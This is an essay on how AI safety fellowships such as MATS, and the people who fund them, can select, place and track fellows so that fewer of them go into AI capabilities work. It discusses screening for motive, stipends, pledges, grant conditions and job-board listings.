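MATS described its early safeguards in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. In 2023 it advertised mostly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on forums where people discuss AI risk, and on job boards linked to 80,000 Hours and an introductory safety course. People who use these channels tend to worry about AI already, and the adverts cost almost nothing. But these channels miss people outside the community. MATS wanted more postdocs, who made up about 10% of its fellows, and admitted that it probably wasn't reaching them this way.

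That summer MATS also advertised on Twitter and on Rob Miles's popular AI safety video channels. It expected weaker applicants on average, but had not yet seen large numbers of them. The filter has probably weakened since then because a place at MATS now impresses employers, which gives people who want lab jobs a reason to apply regardless of where it advertises.

MATS also kept its stipend well below what its median fellow could earn as an industry intern, though above academic pay. The gap is still wide, since Anthropic pays its fellows more than twice as much in cash. A low stipend saves money, as each extra $1,000 a month for 120 fellows costs $360,000 per cohort, and it puts off people who want a high income now. But it does little to deter people who plan to earn a lab salary later, because three months of low pay are a good investment for them. It also deters people with children or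 debts, however much they care about safety. A funder should therefore set the stipend by who can afford to attend and look elsewhere for evidence of motive.

Required reading is a lower barrier. In 2023 MATS expected fellows to know as much as someone who had finished the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which Redwood's engineering bootcamp had not required. One person who went through MATS twice remembers having to take an online course before the fourth cohort but not before the eighth. Anybody can finish a course, so finishing one is weak evidence of motive, but it does ensure that people have met the arguments about AI safety before they choose a career.

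### Measuring motive, and faking it

MATS has some data on whether it can measure applicants' motives. Its summer 2026 application asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' later choices. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants as people they might take, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth.

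The relationship is modest. If you pick one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Years of involvement in AI safety did slightly worse, at 60%. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in was barely better than chance, at 53%, probably because a count doesn't show how serious each activity was.

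These results show who mentors want, but not who stays in safety research. Mentors may like high scorers for being well read. MATS could, at little cost, keep the scores and check in two or three years whether fellows with low scores are more likely to be doing capabilities work.

Applicants can also easily fake an answer to the ranking question by spending an evening on the safety forums or asking a chatbot which risks MATS takes most seriously. Essays are no better, now that a model can write them. An interview without internet access is harder to cheat in, but applicants can rehearse for it.

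Past choices are harder to invent than stated motives. Selectors can ask applicants about safety work they did before applying or better-paid offers they turned down, and can request a referee who knew their views a year ago. MATS is considering asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. But such evidence favours people who heard about AI safety early and could afford to work on it unpaid.

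To estimate their own effect, programmes need honest answers from applicants about what they would do if no safety job came up. The people choosing fellows shouldn't see these answers, because if they rejected applicants who mentioned an AI lab, applicants would soon learn not to mention one.

### Must applicants believe in catastrophic risk?

In 2025 the fellow who had attended MATS twice argued that it should select much more strongly for concern about AI catastrophe. They wrote that people deeply worried about extinction were the exception in both cohorts. Oliver Habryka had complained that by the end of the programme half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, which the former fellow thought was partly true. But a significant minority of the eighth cohort said in a poll that they had ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger.

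The former fellow suggested that MATS say plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who only wanted a line on their CV. They also wanted a test, taken without the internet or a language model, with questions such as why training might give an AI a drive for power.

A critic of the proposal replied that people can do useful work without believing any of this. Someone can build good software tools for alignment researchers because they enjoy it. The critic argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out and mainly need skilled people. The critic wanted to leave the choice to mentors.

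The argument for selecting on motives is that someone who doesn't care about the risk has no reason to keep building tools for alignment researchers when another job pays more. Curiosity and pride in good work don't solve this, because building stronger AI satisfies both. An early-career programme has no control over what participants do afterwards, so its best way to influence them is to select for and encourage the right motives. A critic of this argument eventually conceded part of it, agreeing that mentors tend to pick whoever will get the current project done and that MATS could correct for this by also considering applicants' long-term plans.

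Supporters of screening have the better argument when the only concern is losing people to capabilities work. A mentor who needs a strong programmer for 12 weeks loses nothing if that programmer later joins a pretraining team. But believing that AI is dangerous is an unreliable safeguard, since some founders of the frontier labs believed it too. An interviewer would learn more by asking how the applicant's own work might speed up AI development, and what would make them turn down a job, than by asking how frightened they are.

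Screening for belief may also change how many exceptional people a programme finds. One participant in the dispute guessed that early MATS cohorts, whose members were chosen more for their interest in a then obscure field, were weaker on average than recent ones but had more exceptional people. They said this was mostly armchair reasoning.

### When a strict screen is worth it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme with 100 places produces 80 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers, and the other 10 fellows do neither. A strict screen halves the number of capabilities researchers but also turns away a fifth of the safety researchers, leaving 5 and 64 respectively. If *v* is the good one safety researcher does and *h* is the harm one capabilities researcher does, the screen prevents 5*h* of harm but loses 16*v* of good, so it is worth using only if *h* is more than 3.2*v*.

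For other programmes, the threshold is 0.4 times the number of safety hires per capabilities hire.

| Safety hires per capabilities hire, before screening | Harm per capabilities hire above which the screen pays |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2*v* |
| 4 | 1.6*v* |
| 1 | 0.4*v* |
| 0.5 | 0.2*v* |

Ryan Kidd's estimate of the break-even ratio implies that the harm from a capabilities hire (*h*) is between 0.1 and 0.2 times the good from a safety hire (*v*). On that view, the screen is worth using only if a programme already sends at least twice as many people into capabilities as into safety. A funder who thinks a capabilities hire does four times as much harm as a safety hire does good should want the screen even if the programme sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities.

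This assumes that the places stay empty, but a popular programme would fill them. Suppose the screen also removes half of the 10 fellows who do neither kind of work. That leaves 74 people and 26 free places. If the programme fills these with people who pass the same screen and go on to the same mix of work, it ends up with about 86 safety researchers and 7 capabilities researchers, which is better on both counts. The drawback is then any difference in quality between the replacements and the people turned away. Even if capabilities hires did no harm, the screen would break even if each replacement safety researcher was worth about 70% of one it had rejected.

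So the depth of the applicant pool matters more than the exact value of *h*. The MATS figures imply that mentors ranked roughly 190 people for about 120 offers in summer 2026. Rejecting everyone in the bottom two fifths by score would have excluded about a fifth of those 190, leaving about 150. MATS could probably have filled its places from those 150, though some mentors would have lost their first choice. Nobody knows whether that cutoff would have halved the number of capabilities hires. The same cutoff would be much riskier for a small bootcamp that struggles to find 30 good applicants.

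### Recruiting people out of capabilities jobs

When someone leaves capabilities research for safety research, the safety field gains a researcher and the capabilities field loses one. If a capabilities researcher does a fifth as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the move is worth as much as adding 1.2 safety researchers. If the harm and good are equal, it is worth as much as adding two. The gain is smaller if the lab quickly hires someone just as good.

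In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours now invites staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI to discuss their careers with its advisers. It gives two former OpenAI employees as examples: Jade Leung, now at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Both had worked on governance or policy at OpenAI, so they are better examples of leaving a lab than of leaving capabilities research. Advice costs little compared with a fellowship, but 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many lab staff it has persuaded to move.

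Ordinary fellowships suit experienced people badly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that it isn't very reasonable to ask an established person to leave their job and take a huge pay cut for three months, with no promise of a job afterwards. The essay recommends approaching people directly, because a recruiter can already judge their work. It also supports BlueDot's career-change grants, but suggests they work best alongside something that involves the person in the field. The MATS residency is a better fit, since it lasts up to two years and pays up to $285,000 a year. Salaries alone would cost $6.6 million a year for 30 residents at the middle of the pay range.

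Shares affect when people can leave. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, before he had earned the right to keep any of his equity, which he said took six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but most people in his position would not have shares from an earlier job. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for their employers for years and presumably kept their shares. 80,000 Hours warns that some lab staff stay longer than they think they should because of the money.

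A recruiter should therefore expect more interest just after shares vest or when staff can first sell them. Most holders at Anthropic can sell from mid-May 2027, and some will then be rich enough to take a nonprofit salary. A funder who wants to hire them should have jobs ready by then. The approach could fail if the recruits can't discuss what they know, or if they bring the lab's assumptions with them. It also needs employers who can use senior people, and the field's shortage of supervisors helps because these recruits could fill that role.

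### Mentors, topics and written plans

At MATS, mentors choose their fellows and largely decide what they work on, so the programme influences research topics mainly through its choice of mentors. Choosing different mentors can change the topics quickly. In one earlier cohort, between a third and a half of the projects were on the internal workings of models, and MATS moved away from that concentration after people criticised it.

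A programme could limit the share of mentors who work at frontier labs, since a reference from a lab mentor carries most weight at that lab. This has a serious drawback, because labs employ many of the best mentors, and they charge little for their time. A milder measure is to give each fellow who has a lab mentor a second mentor from outside the labs, who can also write a reference. At an hour a week per fellow, 60 fellows would need 720 hours of this mentoring over 12 weeks. Paying for those hours wouldn't take much money, but the outside mentors have very little time to spare.

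Research topics matter too, because a fellow who spends three months making models better at long tasks leaves with a portfolio that a capabilities team will like. The research definition in Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* is a useful starting point. It doesn't count making AI systems generally more competent as safety research unless the work is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. But this exception is so wide that Dario Amodei could have written such a plan for his work on scaling up language models at OpenAI.

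In 2023 MATS asked fellows for a written plan a month into the main programme. Each plan had to describe a way AI might cause harm, explain how the research would help address it, and list outputs with deadlines. MATS also told fellows to learn their mentors' views without simply deferring to them, and several fellows switched mentors when their interests diverged.

A plan like this takes a few days of a fellow's time and probably improves the research. It is a weak safeguard, because a clever fellow can connect almost any project to some danger, and the mentor has already agreed to the project by the time the plan is written. It would work better if someone outside the mentor's group read the plan before the project began and could ask for changes. That reader should also ask who would use the results first. If the answer is a product team, the fellow should probably pick a different project.

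### Helping graduates find work outside the labs

Many fellows join the labs because no other employer has room for them, so helping them find other jobs may keep more of them out of capabilities work than any screening would. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested several measures.

One proposal was for each mentor to complete a standard evaluation of the fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Employers said ordinary academic references were nearly useless because every professor praises their students. A common form would take each mentor perhaps an hour per fellow, and would help fellows whose mentors an employer doesn't know. But mentors may start to inflate their scores, and fellows can also show good evaluations to capabilities teams.

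Some organisations also wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship but would produce less research. A trial at a nonprofit gives the fellow a reference there. But if several candidates compete for one job, most of them will be looking for work again after a month.

Another suggestion was to give fellows practice with large shared codebases and computing clusters, as in a company. This would make them more useful to safety organisations, but capabilities teams would find them at least as useful. A funder worried about losing people to capabilities work should therefore give it lower priority than the employers did.

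Employers recommended placing fellows who are going into policy directly in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Many technically strong candidates don't know how a government makes decisions and can't learn it from reading. These placements lead people away from capabilities work more reliably than technical training does, though not always away from labs. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* lists governments and the three leading AI companies among the places its alumni have gone.

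80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers who need to fill a particular post. In a recruitment notice, it said that roughly half of the people hired through these searches had never been in its database, and that it wanted closer partnerships with fellowships. A fellowship could send it the details of graduates who consent, at almost no cost. The figure is also some evidence that employers often prefer people from outside the usual pipeline.

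Longer extensions give fellows time to finish research and find a job. Each extension costs at least $46,000 in stipends, and MATS has not published a comparison that would show whether extensions keep people in safety work. If the outside jobs don't exist, an extension only delays the problem. A funder could instead offer part of the money to an employer to cover a graduate's first six months of salary, on condition that someone there supervises them.

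### New organisations and higher salaries

Funders can also create jobs by backing new groups. In 2023 Hobbhahn proposed a starter grant for groups of up to five people, worth $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or $0.5 million to $1.5 million for a full group. He thought the members could disband without hard feelings if the work went badly. Kairos is now using part of its $50 million to help start new organisations.

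A company like Mechanize, which builds training tasks for the labs, can speed up AI without training a frontier model itself. This weakens Hobbhahn's argument that most new organisations pose little risk of turning to capabilities work because nobody with less than about $50 million could train a model near the frontier. His other safeguards are more useful: funding leaders with a record of caring about safety, choosing research that isn't closely tied to capabilities, and having trusted outsiders check the balance between safety and capabilities before results are published.

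Salary support would reduce the pay gap directly, but paying it to every safety researcher is wasteful. Suppose a programme's 100 graduates include 80 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers, and an extra $50,000 a year would persuade 5 of the 10 to do safety work instead. The funder can't tell who needs persuading, so it pays all 85 safety researchers, which costs $4.25 million a year. That is $850,000 a year for each person persuaded, several times the cost of hiring another researcher.

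Salary support for a few senior people makes more sense. If an extra $150,000 a year keeps a researcher at a nonprofit where they supervise four juniors, it protects five safety jobs for $30,000 each per year. The nonprofit has to explain to other staff why one colleague earns so much more. Some of the money will go to people who would have stayed anyway, so a funder should ask to see the competing offer.

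### Grant conditions and pledges

The Future of Life Institute is the clearest case of a safety funder that penalises graduates for joining labs. Its PhD fellowships pay tuition, $40,000 a year and a $10,000 research fund. Fellows must agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. They choose the charity jointly with the institute. The condition covers companies racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong binding regulation, and applies even to jobs on their safety teams. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

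The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year and carry the same condition. A fellow who left for a lab job at $200,000 would keep $100,000 before tax, which would remove most of the financial reason to move, but at $500,000 they would still keep $250,000.

The institute lists 17 PhD fellowship winners and four postdoctoral winners, too few to show whether the condition changes where people go. It is not accepting applications this autumn while it reconsiders the programme, and has not said when it will resume.

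The condition makes sense for a funder who thinks all lab jobs do harm, but a funder who counts some safety jobs at labs as gains would be penalising outcomes it wants. The condition also treats a safety tester and a pretraining engineer alike, so it gives someone who has decided to join a lab no reason to choose the safer job. It might not cover jobs at a start-up that sells training tasks to the labs. And unless every fellowship adopts a similar condition, applicants who want to keep their options open can apply elsewhere, including many who would have done good safety work.

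A simple repayment clause would recover a little money but change few decisions. If MATS required fellows who went into capabilities research to return their $19,200 stipend, each fellow would owe about five weeks' pay at the rate Anthropic gives its trainees. A lab could easily cover that with a signing bonus.

Medicine has much more experience with such arrangements. Governments and charities pay for a health worker's training or loans, and the person agrees to work for some years in an area that lacks staff. In 2009 Till Bärnighausen and David Bloom reviewed 43 studies of these schemes. On average, about 71% of participants had completed their service or were still doing it. Most of the relevant studies found that participants were less likely than others to stay in the place they had gone to, but more likely to work in some underserved area in the long run.

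None of the 43 studies was a randomised trial. The schemes may have attracted people who wanted to work in poor or remote areas anyway, much as some MATS fellows would have done safety research without MATS. A funder can also easily check that a nurse works at a rural clinic, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a job at OpenAI is safety research. An obligation in AI safety would therefore probably work less well than one in medicine, and would cause more disputes.

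Even a temporary obligation could be valuable to a funder with short timelines. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the first two years of a long career account for 36% of its value. But the obligation would need to lead to two years of safety research, and a rule that only forbids lab jobs doesn't guarantee that.

Voluntary pledges avoid the legal trouble. Luc Brinkman suggested one in which people promise to spend the coming years on AI safety, and to donate 10% of their income to the field if they don't. If they returned to safety work, they could reclaim the money to support it. Brinkman wasn't convinced it was a good idea and worried that outsiders might find it cult-like. People who tried hard but couldn't find a safety job would also owe the donation, while someone on a lab's safety team would owe nothing. One reader worried about people binding their future selves in unhealthy ways,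 and preferred a public list of currently committed people, who could remove their names.

An OpenAI safety researcher has suggested a pledge for people already inside labs. Signatories would refuse capabilities work, check whether each supposed safety project does more good than harm, and stay in touch with people outside whose judgement they respect. The researcher says he has followed roughly these rules for five years. Critics replied that people break such promises when it matters, and that signatories would find reasons to think their own projects were good. The promise to keep outside contacts seems the most useful part, and a fellowship could support it by inviting alumni back every year.

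*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Lab staff would agree to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months once enough people at every frontier lab had signed. This addresses the worry that one person's refusal changes nothing, but a single lab with too few signatures could keep the pledge from ever taking effect.

For most funders, the best condition is that fellows agree to report their employer, team and kind of work for three years. This deters almost nobody and gives funders data on where fellows end up, which they need to judge everything else about the programme.

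### What job boards should list

A programme's graduates will also use public job boards, and 80,000 Hours runs the best known one in the field. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that the charity should stop sending people to OpenAI. The company had promised 20% of the computing power it had at the time to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more powerful AI, but Raemon said the team got far less. OpenAI had also used secret agreements to stop former staff from criticising it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need skills and knowledge of the company that a job board couldn't select for.

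Conor Barnes, who runs the board, shared much of this distrust but kept some of the jobs. He had already limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to protect its models from theft, and that the world is better off if it succeeds. The limit was a change from earlier that year, when a colleague had defended listing non-safety jobs at labs because they could be the best career step for some people.

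Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI labelled a capabilities job "alignment", and guessed with 60% confidence that one current listing was such a job. Barnes answered that he increasingly judged jobs by team. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goals became less focused on safety. Raemon objected that this relied too heavily on the company's own descriptions, given its broken promises.

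Barnes's two tests are good, and a funder can use them to decide whether a graduate's job still counts as safety work. But a team could do a year of product work before failing the first, and some valuable security work never leads to a publication.

The 80,000 Hours job board still lists jobs at the labs, labelled as including only safety, policy and security roles. It shows 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for a total of 95, compared with 33 at Redwood, Apollo and FAR AI combined. The label is clearer than the old arrangement, but many users will still head towards the labs simply because they have more listings.

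80,000 Hours currently endorses the jobs it lists, not the organisations offering them. It says that taking a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good almost never makes sense, and in close cases it prefers employers that do good overall. Its staff normally spend less than a minute on each listing when the organisation and type of job are familiar. That is too little time to tell a safety team from a product team with a safety title, so a fellowship shouldn't treat a listing as proof that a job is safety work.

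In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress. The charity didn't change its rules for labs, but lab jobs will now make up a larger share of the listings experienced users see.

Removing all lab jobs from its job board would cost 80,000 Hours little money and would stop it from lending the labs its reputation. But determined applicants would still find the jobs on the companies' own websites, while others might miss good security or testing roles. A fellowship has the easier option of sending its graduates a shorter list that puts jobs outside the labs first and describes what each lab team has published in the past year.

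### Warning signs

Before the first cohort starts, when nobody has a result to defend, a funder should decide what would make it change or stop the grant. It can start from its own estimate of harm. If it thinks a capabilities researcher does twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the programme stops being worthwhile when it adds one capabilities researcher for every two safety researchers. The funder should step in well before that, perhaps at one for every four.

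| Warning sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The programme can't say where a quarter of its graduates work | Pay for someone to look them up before renewing |
| It doubles its places while outside employers hire no faster | Fund jobs or extensions instead of more places |
| Most placements depend on a few lab mentors | Add outside mentors and a separate reference for each fellow |
| Adverts stop mentioning the risks and start selling lab careers | Make the old wording a condition of renewal |
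| A lab team that hires many graduates publishes no safety work for a year | Stop counting those jobs in full until the team explains |
| Staff change definitions after seeing the results | Have an outsider classify the jobs |
| Capabilities hires exceed the agreed limit in two cohorts running | Pause growth, change selection, and stop if the next cohort is no better |
| Leaders help graduates start a capabilities company, or hide that they have | Stop the grant |

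The two-cohort rule exists because results from small cohorts vary widely by chance. If 10% of a bootcamp's graduates go into capabilities work on average, a cohort of 30 should include three, but about 7% of the time it will include six or more by chance. In a fellowship with 120 graduates, the share would almost never double by chance, so one bad cohort warrants a quick investigation.

The funder should also investigate if even one graduate founds a capabilities company, however good the programme's percentages look. It should find out whether the programme supplied the idea, the co-founders or the introductions to investors. If it supplied none of them, closing the programme probably wouldn't prevent similar companies. If staff knew about the plan and helped, the problem lies with the staff, and better screening of applicants won't fix it.

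A funder that stops a grant should still pay for the fellows already admitted and help them look for work. Some will have turned down other offers, and a sudden cancellation would leave them needing a job quickly while the labs are hiring.
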